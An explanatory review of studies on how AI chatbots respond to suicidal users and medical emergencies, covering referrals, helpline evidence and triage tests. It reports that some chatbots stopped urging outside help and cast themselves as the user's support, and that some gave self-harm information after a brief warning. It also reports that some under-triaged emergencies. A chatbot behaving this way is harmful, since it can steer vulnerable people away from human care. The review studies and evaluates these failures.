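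But people sometimes want promises that a chatbot can't honestly make. Almost half had received a promise of confidentiality from a chatbot, and 70% of them thought chatbots should make such promises. If a company may review conversations, its chatbot can't honestly promise that they are confidential.

### Six replies to a suicidal message

The survey then asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. Three replies centred on crisis resources or a handoff, and the other three on the conversation.

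| Possible reply | Type |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge the person, then show standard crisis resources | Resources or handoff |
| Show standard crisis resources immediately, before continuing | Resources or handoff |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Resources or handoff |
| Ask a few questions about safety and context, then give tailored resources or next steps | Conversation |
| Ask what kind of help the person wants, and stay present while offering options | Conversation |
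| Continue talking, and give resources only on request or if immediate danger becomes clear | Conversation |

The highest-ranked response overall was to acknowledge the person and then show resources, ahead of showing resources immediately. Opinion was split on connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

To compare people at different levels of risk, Varadarajan and colleagues calculated a preference score for each participant. The score is the average rank of the three conversation replies minus the average rank of the three resource or handoff replies. Rank 1 is the best, so a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a handoff. The score ranges from −3 to +3.

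Suppose a participant ranks the resource and handoff replies 1, 3 and 5 (average 3) and the conversation replies 2, 4 and 6 (average 4). The score is 4 − 3 = +1, a moderate preference for resources or a handoff.

The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.54 among those who had had them. Among people with two or more signs of risk, it was +0.07, so on average this group had almost no preference between the two kinds of reply. They were much less keen than the others on the reply that crisis experts would most want them to have, though they did not reject help. An average near zero could also reflect sharp disagreement, with some people strongly for a handoff and others strongly against it.

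The score is also weak because it combines two very different actions. The person can ignore a phone number, but connecting them to a human brings someone else into the conversation. We can't tell from the fall in the score which action people at higher risk liked less.

### Whether designers should follow the preference

People who have been suicidal may give standard responses lower scores because of experiences that others haven't had. They may have rung a helpline and found it useless, or have seen the same number so often that they no longer notice it. They may also have more to lose, because telling someone about suicidal thoughts can lead to being hospitalised. If so, their scores are evidence that standard responses work badly for the people they are meant to help.

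But suicidal thoughts can themselves make people less willing to seek help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. Varadarajan and colleagues also discuss a theory of suicide in which believing oneself to be a burden contributes to the wish to die. If this explanation is right, the preference results partly from being suicidal, and a chatbot that followed it would be deferring to the thoughts that keep the person from help.

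The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true of the same person. Participants were also judging a reply to an unnamed "someone". Participants who had been suicidal may have pictured themselves, and the others a stranger who needed rescuing.

The participants least keen on a handoff also reported the most trouble with chatbots, which makes their preference for more conversation look riskier. People with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit from AI as the others, but also more reliance on it and more harmful or destabilising experiences. Overall, 54% of participants said a chatbot had at some point normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among the 21 who had stayed in a psychiatric unit that year, 90.5% said so. These are participants' own judgements of what the chatbot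 did, and people in greater distress may have had different conversations.

Designers should therefore follow people's preferences about how a chatbot offers help, but not about whether it does. The most popular reply is a good model because it responds to the person and then gives the number. A chatbot can also explain what would happen on a call and ask what the person fears about it. It shouldn't wait for a suicidal person to ask for the number, because they may be least willing to ask at that moment.

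Whether to connect someone immediately is a harder choice, because a fifth of participants ranked it first and a quarter ranked it last. It could be the best thing a chatbot does for the first group, but forcing it on the second might make them close the app. A clear offer that the person can accept with one click respects both groups, though some people who need help will refuse it.

### Whether a suggestion leads to a person

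People may like a referral and still not use it. In the survey, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support. Varadarajan and colleagues report that 97.9% of these people endorsed it, but this figure appears to exclude those who said it depends on the situation. With those answers included, 80.3% said chatbots should do it, 18% said it depends and 1.7% said they should not.

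Participants also reported what happened during or after their conversations. The researchers compared these reports with how often a chatbot had made each kind of suggestion, and expressed the links as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no link, and an odds ratio of 2 means the odds double. For example, if one person in five contacts a friend, the odds are 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 2 to 4, or one person in three.

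Suggesting professional support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86) or a trusted person (0.91, 0.59 to 1.39). Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). It was also more closely linked to contacting a professional than suggesting professional support was.

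The interval for professional referrals is wide, and includes both a one-third drop in the odds of contacting a professional and a worthwhile 86% rise, so the survey does not show that these referrals fail. An effect would also have been hard to detect, because nearly everyone had received such a suggestion and many were already seeing a professional. Being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional, with an odds ratio of 2.33.

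The result for friends is more encouraging, but the suggestion may not have caused the contact. A woman who often talks about her sister is more likely to get a suggestion to ring her, but also more likely to ring her without one. Someone who had already spoken to a friend may have told the chatbot, which then encouraged them to speak to the friend again. Participants answered only once, about a whole year, so the survey cannot show whether the suggestion or the contact came first.

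The same problem could hide a benefit of professional referrals. Chatbots probably make them most often to people in the worst distress, who may find it hardest to seek help. A referral could make each of them slightly more likely to seek help, yet as a group they could still do so no more often than people who never needed a referral. The researchers adjusted some of their analyses for distress and past suicidal thoughts, but no such adjustment can account for everything that put a person at risk at the time.

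Having a chatbot suggest contacting a friend and help write the message still deserves a proper test, because it addresses the reason most participants gave for using AI.

### When the user says no

Companies and researchers usually test whether a chatbot makes a referral, but many people will turn it down. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond when that happens. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

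Each conversation began with one of 15 messages that clinicians on the team had adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale. Some expressed a wish to be dead, others thoughts of suicide, and the most serious an intention to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined. If the next reply still contained a referral, the user declined again, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history for ten more messages, which tested whether the chatbot would bring up the suicide risk again.

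Every chatbot passed the usual test of whether the first reply contains a referral. Across all conversations, 99.7% of first replies did, nearly always to a named service. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept referring after the user refused. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. The table shows seven of the 17 chatbots, from most to least persistent.

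| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
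| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

The persistence score alone would be a poor way to rank these chatbots. The script stopped counting at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that first asked whether the person was safe would score zero, even if it would have returned to the referral later. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety in every reply after a refusal, and in three-quarters of its conversations it referred the user again after the change of subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe.

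The sooner a chatbot stopped referring users to outside help, the more often it presented itself as their source of support. Across the 17 chatbots, the correlation between persistence in referring and this habit was −0.80, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis lines, and the user said they would rather keep talking to it. It replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked about safety, but no longer mentioned outside help. Such a reply is comforting for someone who came to a chatbot to avoid burdening people, and it may make it easier for them not to tell anyone.

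The chatbots almost never asked why the user was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, 173 (2%) asked what was getting in the way. Some of the scripted refusals included a reason the chatbot could have asked about, such as the claim that talking to someone else wouldn't fix anything. Asking about obstacles is central to the gatekeeper training that Kaveladze and colleagues use as their model. The obstacle could be anything from a bad experience with a helpline to a husband who can't be left alone.

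Chatbots responded to the seriousness of the message, but not very much. They kept referring users to help through 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intention to act than when the user had expressed only a wish to be dead. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68% of the most serious conversations and 40% of the least serious.

Nepal and colleagues could compare five pairs of older and newer chatbot versions. The newer version was less persistent in referring people to help in all five, and persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The researchers could not tell why. Companies may have wanted to stop chatbots from nagging people, which would be reasonable if something better replaced the repeated referrals.

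The simulated user had no history and refused in the same words every time. The researchers tested the models through a programming interface, with no system prompt or crisis banner, so the consumer apps may behave differently. Most importantly, no real person was at risk, so the study can't show which response would have helped, because ten repetitions might wear down one person's resistance and drive another away.

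### How well helplines work

The value of a referral depends on the service it leads to. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of support that people can get without a long wait or a formal referral, most of them about crisis lines. Callers and texters consistently felt less distressed or suicidal by the end of the conversation. In one US study of online crisis chats, 45% of suicidal users said they were less suicidal afterwards. Another US study covered 376 people who had called the national line, and 44% of those who received a referral went on to use mental health care. The one service with mixed results was a moderated forum where suicidal people talked to each other, and 12% of its users felt worse.

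The reviewers call the evidence for crisis lines robust, but they did not formally grade the quality of the studies. In *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) graded 33 earlier studies and judged that 80% had a high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. Most had no comparison group, so some callers might have calmed down without the call, and many left out the callers at highest risk.

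The better of the two trials covered 1,507 calls to the US national line and compared counsellors who had received suicide intervention training with counsellors who had not. Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call. This is good evidence that the quality of the conversation matters, but the trial did not compare calling with not calling. Quality has also varied widely. In a study of US calls from 2003 and 2004, counsellors did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls.

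More recent evidence links a crisis line to fewer suicides among young people. The United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988 in July 2022, and calls more than doubled. By the end of 2024, 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 had died by suicide since the change, 11% fewer than the 39,901 researchers expected from earlier trends, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

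The ten states where use of the 988 hotline grew most had 18.2% fewer deaths than expected, and the ten where it grew least had 10.6% fewer. This fits the idea that the hotline saves lives. But deaths were also well below expected in the states where use grew least, so something else was probably helping too. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who was not involved in the study, points out that states where more people call may also spend more on other suicide prevention.

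On balance, it makes sense for a chatbot to offer a helpline. Most callers feel better afterwards, and the data on deaths are encouraging. But the evidence is not strong enough to assume that someone is safe once they have the number, or that a helpline suits everyone.

### How many people follow an online referral

Most people who see a helpline online don't contact it. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) placed an advertisement for the US national helpline next to searches related to suicide. Google showed it 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, or about six calls per thousand showings. Some of those searching were probably in no danger, so these figures don't measure how often suicidal people refuse help.

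In a second campaign, in Australia, people whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent clicked on 3.5% of the advertisements, compared with 6.3% for people searching for help. The preference scores similarly showed less interest among people in more obvious danger. But those who did click were at least as likely as other visitors to use the website, so clicking may be the hardest step.

The closest evidence on chatbot referrals comes from the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline, whose website has an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people take the test each month. Seventy percent score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% of all test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial aimed at raising this figure. Its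 participants had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to contact the helpline.

Everyone in the trial chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then received a message addressing that reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help. The other group received the usual general advice. Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the first group and 35.7% of the second clicked through to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored message did make people say they were more likely to make contact later, but the researchers could not check whether they did.

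The most common reason, which 27% chose, was that their problems were not serious enough. All of them had scored in the severe range. Chatbots could correct this mistake by telling people that helplines are for them too, but the trial suggests that a well-written paragraph is not enough.

The more important result may be that roughly a third of both groups clicked, whereas fewer than one in ten test-takers normally reaches the contact page. Both groups had just thought about what was stopping them and were then given a clear choice between leaving and contacting the helpline. Either step might have helped. But the comparison is loose because these people had volunteered for research, and more than a third of those who started did not finish.

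Unlike the Dutch website, a chatbot can respond to the person's answer. If someone says they are afraid of the police turning up, it can explain when a helpline would call the police. It is still unknown whether this brings more people to human help.

### The trial that would settle it

Research still lacks a randomised trial of what a chatbot does after a suicidal user declines a referral. In such a trial, every participant would get a warm acknowledgement and the crisis number. If they declined the referral, the chatbot would repeat it to one group. It would ask a second group what was making contact hard and help them write to someone they trust. It would offer a third group a conversation with a trained counsellor inside the chat.

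Random assignment would remove the survey's main weakness, because the three groups would start out alike in their friendships, distress and willingness to seek help. Researchers have run trials with people in crisis online before. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned users of Koko, a mental health app, to test an automated way of getting more people to use crisis services. A chatbot company could ask adults to join such a trial while they are well, much as Trusted Contact asks them to choose a contact in advance.

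The main outcome should be whether the person reached another human within a week, confirmed with the helpline's records if the person agrees. Clicks are too weak a measure, and a chatbot could score well on satisfaction by replacing human help. The researchers should also track suicide attempts and reliance on the chatbot for several months. They would need to have clinicians on call and include people at high risk, whom much of the helpline research has wrongly excluded.

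Such a trial is feasible. Suppose 20% of people normally reach someone within a week, and a better reply would raise this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group, or about 1,730 if the dropout rate matched the Dutch trial's. Detecting a fall in suicide attempts from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 people in each group. Few clinics could recruit that many, but OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT.

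## Whether people and chatbots recognise an emergency

Before a chatbot can refer someone to help, connect them to a counsellor or set off an alert, the user or the chatbot has to recognise the danger. Users who set their own limits trust themselves to do this, while companies rely partly on the chatbot. Researchers have tested both most directly in medicine, where doctors can agree on the right answer in advance and then count how often people and chatbots reach it.

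### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action in each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five actions: looking after themselves at home, seeing their family doctor routinely, seeking urgent primary care, going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. They also named the conditions they thought might be responsible, and the researchers checked these against lists from four other doctors.

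The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since superseded all three.

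For comparison, the researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models, with no person in between.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Across all four groups, people chose the right action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

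The models weren't reliable on their own either. They nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the right action only 56% of the time on average. A model can recognise that a headache might be a bleed in the brain and still be wrong about whether to call an ambulance, which is what the person with the headache mainly needs to know.

In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concluded from this trial and a test of ChatGPT Health that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. The trial alone doesn't justify such broad advice, because people who used a search engine or their own judgement were no better at choosing what to do than those who used a chatbot.

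### Where the exchange broke down

Bean and colleagues found that models given a whole scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with people, the models mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time, and people included one in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time. The models missed some relevant conditions because they did not get all the details, but even more often, people left out conditions the models had mentioned.

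In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message left out information that the model needed. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Patients often can't tell which details matter. Someone with a severe headache might describe the pain and mention a stressful week, but not say that the headache came on within seconds, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain that a doctor would ask about.

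People also struggled to pick the correct conditions from those the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The model itself caused some of the failures. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, it gave an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number. People can hardly learn when to trust a system that gives opposite advice after a small change in wording.

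Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which steered the model towards a narrow answer. One explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it later to check the model's suggestions. This was a sensible test, but it would be risky in a real emergency because the missing detail might be the one that shows the danger.

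Standard tests of medical models would have missed much of this. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to scenarios in which people using them scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it chose the right action 57% of the time, and its results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

The participants were not ill, and nobody knows whether real fear would have made them more careful or more hasty. Today's models have more medical knowledge, but that addresses only part of the problem. A chatbot that asked how the headache started and finished with one clear instruction might prevent many of the failures in the trial. We would need another trial with human participants to find out whether newer chatbots do this well enough.

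### Whether people notice a bad answer

Participants in the Oxford trial had trouble choosing between a model's suggestions. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether people can tell a good medical answer from a bad one. They had a language model answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, a telemedicine website. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

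The researchers recruited 300 people for three experiments. In the first two, each participant read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor, an accurate answer from the model or an inaccurate one from the model. When asked where an answer came from, participants were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

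Other participants, who didn't know the source of the answers, rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. But they rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors', and said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice even when it could do harm or send them to get care they didn't need. They may have noticed some difference between the model's accurate and inaccurate answers, but not enough to protect them from the inaccurate ones.

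Some of the inaccurate answers may have been harmless, because the category included answers that most physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Some of the doctors' replies were hurried forum posts with typing errors, so they were not a very high standard to match. The model is old by current standards, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. Participants were judging other people's questions, and might have thought harder if the symptoms had been their own.

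Even so, the experiment gives a reason to doubt the 56% of regular users in the KFF survey who were sure they could spot false health information from AI. People found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the answers were accurate. Clear writing helps when the advice is right, but readers can't use it to judge accuracy.

### How ChatGPT Health handled emergencies

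In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about their health. OpenAI describes it as a tool for support rather than diagnosis. Soon afterwards, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the tool judges urgency.

The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, by preparing two versions of 30 medical scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Testing each vignette with all 16 combinations of these factors produced 960 responses. Three physicians had decided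 how urgent each case was, and in half of the vignettes they thought only one level of urgency was right.

| Right advice | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. It sent most of the people who could have stayed at home to a doctor, which wastes time but is rarely dangerous. In 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it told the person to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. News reports focused on this under-triage.

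The 52% comes from only four vignettes, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a person with diabetes has too little insulin and acid builds up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses but ketoacidosis in only five of 32. In the asthma case, it noted that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

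The researchers also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. None of its 128 responses recommended less urgent care than was needed. It seems to have recognised emergencies that were obvious from the start but struggled when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop. The man with chest pain and an aching jaw has well-known warning signs, so he might fare better than someone with slowly worsening asthma, although a heart attack was not one of the four textbook cases.

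Reassurance from relatives had less effect than some accounts of the study suggest. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 3.3% of responses without a reassuring comment and in 13.3% with one. Only 21 of these 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a reassuring comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases, reassurance had no significant effect. A remark such as "my wife thinks it's nothing" can therefore sway the chatbot, but the study does not show that it often makes the chatbot miss an emergency.

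### What the 52% measures

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. It told Medical Economics (*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026) that people answer follow-up questions in a conversation with the product, whereas the researchers asked for one recommendation after one message. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the product before a wider release.

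OpenAI stands to benefit from this argument, but independent researchers have found some support for it. The original test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same 60 vignettes but changed how the models had to answer. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose makers have since released newer models.

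The researchers used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's own style. They asked the model to answer with a letter in some runs and let it answer freely in others.

| Wording and type of answer | Correct across all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
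| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The models did about equally well overall, but they under-triaged between 17% and 50% of the emergencies. Free answers did worst, which seems to undermine OpenAI's objection. But every free answer counted as under-triage told the person to see a doctor soon, and none advised waiting more than two days.

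The models typically told the person who may have ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the results were high or they couldn't check. The language models that graded the answers had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. When the models being tested had to answer with a letter, they all chose the emergency department every time.

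A clinician reviewed 23 of the models' answers and rated 20 as safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the sample was small and deliberately included difficult cases. The clinician also doubted that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. Asthma accounts for most of the original 52%, so that figure depends partly on a judgement that doctors may dispute.

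The replication does not show that ChatGPT Health triages emergencies correctly, because the team couldn't get access to it and tested other models instead. The fairest comparison uses the four emergency vignettes as they were before the original researchers varied the patient's details. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four. An earlier version of the replication attributed under-triage to the test format instead of the models' ability. The team has since narrowed that claim, because the models gave a new answer in each format and the team could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how they scored it.

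The 52% therefore shows only that ChatGPT Health could give dangerously mild advice about two conditions when it had to decide without asking any questions. It is not an estimate of how many real emergencies the product misses, and how often it would give such advice in an ordinary conversation is still unknown.

The scores also don't capture the risk that a plan a clinician rates as safe will fail when a patient has to carry it out. About 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% asked the person at least one question. Doctors do the same, but they notice if the patient doesn't answer. A frightened person who reads "go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" still has to find the test strips, understand the reading and act on it. In the Oxford trial, people often left out key information and overlooked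 correct suggestions.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and receive answers scripted by researchers. This would test whether a chatbot asks the right questions, but it would still need a companion trial with real people, who might not know the answers.

Somewhat newer models also under-triage some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covers patients' questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 responses to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 88% of its responses, and Grok 4.1 in 68%. These rates are imprecise because there were so few responses, and ChatGPT-5.5's true under-triage rate could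 plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Newer versions of all three chatbots have since come out, so these figures are better evidence that chatbots differ than of how good each one is now.

### Suicide risk in a single message

Doctors can usually agree on the right answer in medical tests. Suicide risk is harder to judge because two people may write the same words and be in very different danger. Nepal and colleagues found in September 2026 that current models nearly always offer a referral when someone openly expresses suicidal thoughts. The models have more trouble when the person doesn't say what is wrong.

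For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) collected 2,044 messages from public datasets of mental health conversations and forum posts. About 60% showed no crisis, and the rest included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe anxiety and violent thoughts. Five models answered each message three times, with no earlier conversation as context. A separate run of gpt-4o-mini, one of the five models, then scored every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience.

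| Model | Harmful answers, all messages | Harmful answers, self-harm messages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 0.26% | at most 1.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.47% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.51% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 17.51% |

The overall rates are low mainly because most of the messages came from people who were not in crisis. The rates were several times higher for self-harm, and the gap between models was much wider. For messages about suicidal thoughts, gpt-5-nano gave harmful answers 0.35% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 6.4%. At ChatGPT's scale, even 0.35% could mean thousands of harmful answers a week.

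All five models did worse with indirect messages, such as a factual question, asked without a stated reason, whose answer could help someone hurt themselves. A nurse, a novelist and a person in danger might all ask it in the same words. Some models answered, although they could classify the same kind of message as a sign of crisis when asked to. Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Scout often gave a brief warning and then the harmful information. A test that checks only for a warning or a referral would count such an answer as a success.

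The scores are approximate. The scoring model was within one point of the human raters 84% of the time, while the human raters were that close to each other 95% of the time. The model also scored its own answers, but it gave them the lowest average of the five, so it showed no obvious bias towards them. Most of the models were small or fast versions, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The difference between gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5-nano suggests that companies can reduce harmful answers considerably.

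A crisis banner is supposed to catch some emergencies that the reply misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed its banner for the 988 crisis line unpredictably. In one vignette, a 27-year-old wrote about suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger.

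They then tested 14 suicide-related vignettes, and the banner appeared for only four. It appeared more reliably for a person who had not thought about how they might end their life than for people who had, although clinicians treat such thoughts as a sign of greater danger. The test's exam-like instructions may have interfered with detection. ChatGPT Health also wrote a reply each time, and it advised the 27-year-old to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted as reasonable. The banner is still a poor backup if adding a blood test can make it disappear.

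### Danger that builds up over a conversation

Someone who is struggling may never send a message that looks alarming on its own. They may ask for a recipe and mention that they've hardly eaten, then ask for help with an email and mention that they aren't sleeping. Each remark is weak evidence of danger because many people who are not at risk write the same thing.

A detector can miss a large rise in risk if it judges such remarks one at a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.15% of users are at risk and that each of five remarks is four times as common among them as among everyone else. One remark raises the chance that a person is at risk from 0.15% to about 0.6%, which is far too low to act on. If the remarks are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, so all five multiply them by 1,024 and raise the chance to about 61%. The true rise would be smaller because real signs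 overlap (people who sleep badly often eat badly too), but a detector that sees only one message at a time would miss it completely.

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models connect a user's separate hints that something is wrong. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Every scenario used the same 21 user messages about everyday things like cooking and replying to a friend, with five hints added. In one version, all five hints were in the last message, and in the other, there was one in every fifth message.

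Two of the support workers decided whether a good reply to the last message in each scenario would gently suggest support, firmly tell the user to seek it, or put the task aside to deal with the user's safety first. They expected almost the same reply whether the hints came together or separately. The table shows how often the models at least gently suggested support, and how often they met the support workers' standard.

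| Model | Suggested support, hints together | Suggested support, hints spread out | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 71% | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 31% | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100% | 68% | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 57% | 26% | 4% |

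All six models gave weaker replies when the hints were spread out, and four gave far weaker ones. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick still suggested some support more often than not, but rarely as firmly as the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the person's distress in 57% of the conversations with spread-out hints, compared with 1% when the hints came together.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the models received the whole conversation each time and 21 short messages are not much text for them. Peart and colleagues suggest that companies have built their safeguards around open statements of crisis, which are easier to write rules for and to test. They also point to differences between companies' guidelines. Anthropic asks Claude to look after the user's interests even when the user hasn't raised them, while OpenAI puts more weight on what the user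 asked for. The experiment cannot show whether these guidelines caused the gap.

The test was harsh in some respects. The researchers scored only the reply to the last message, so a model that had raised its concern halfway through got no credit for it. The scripted user also ignored any question about how they were feeling, which a real person might have answered, and carried on with the next task. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes from the same company as the two best models, but one researcher scored 80 replies separately and agreed with it closely.

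The standard reflects the judgement of two people from one mental health service, and other professionals might prefer a milder response. Someone who mentions a bad night's sleep while asking for a recipe may not want a lecture about seeing a doctor. The large drop is harder to dismiss, because the same people heard the same hints and thought they called for the same response.

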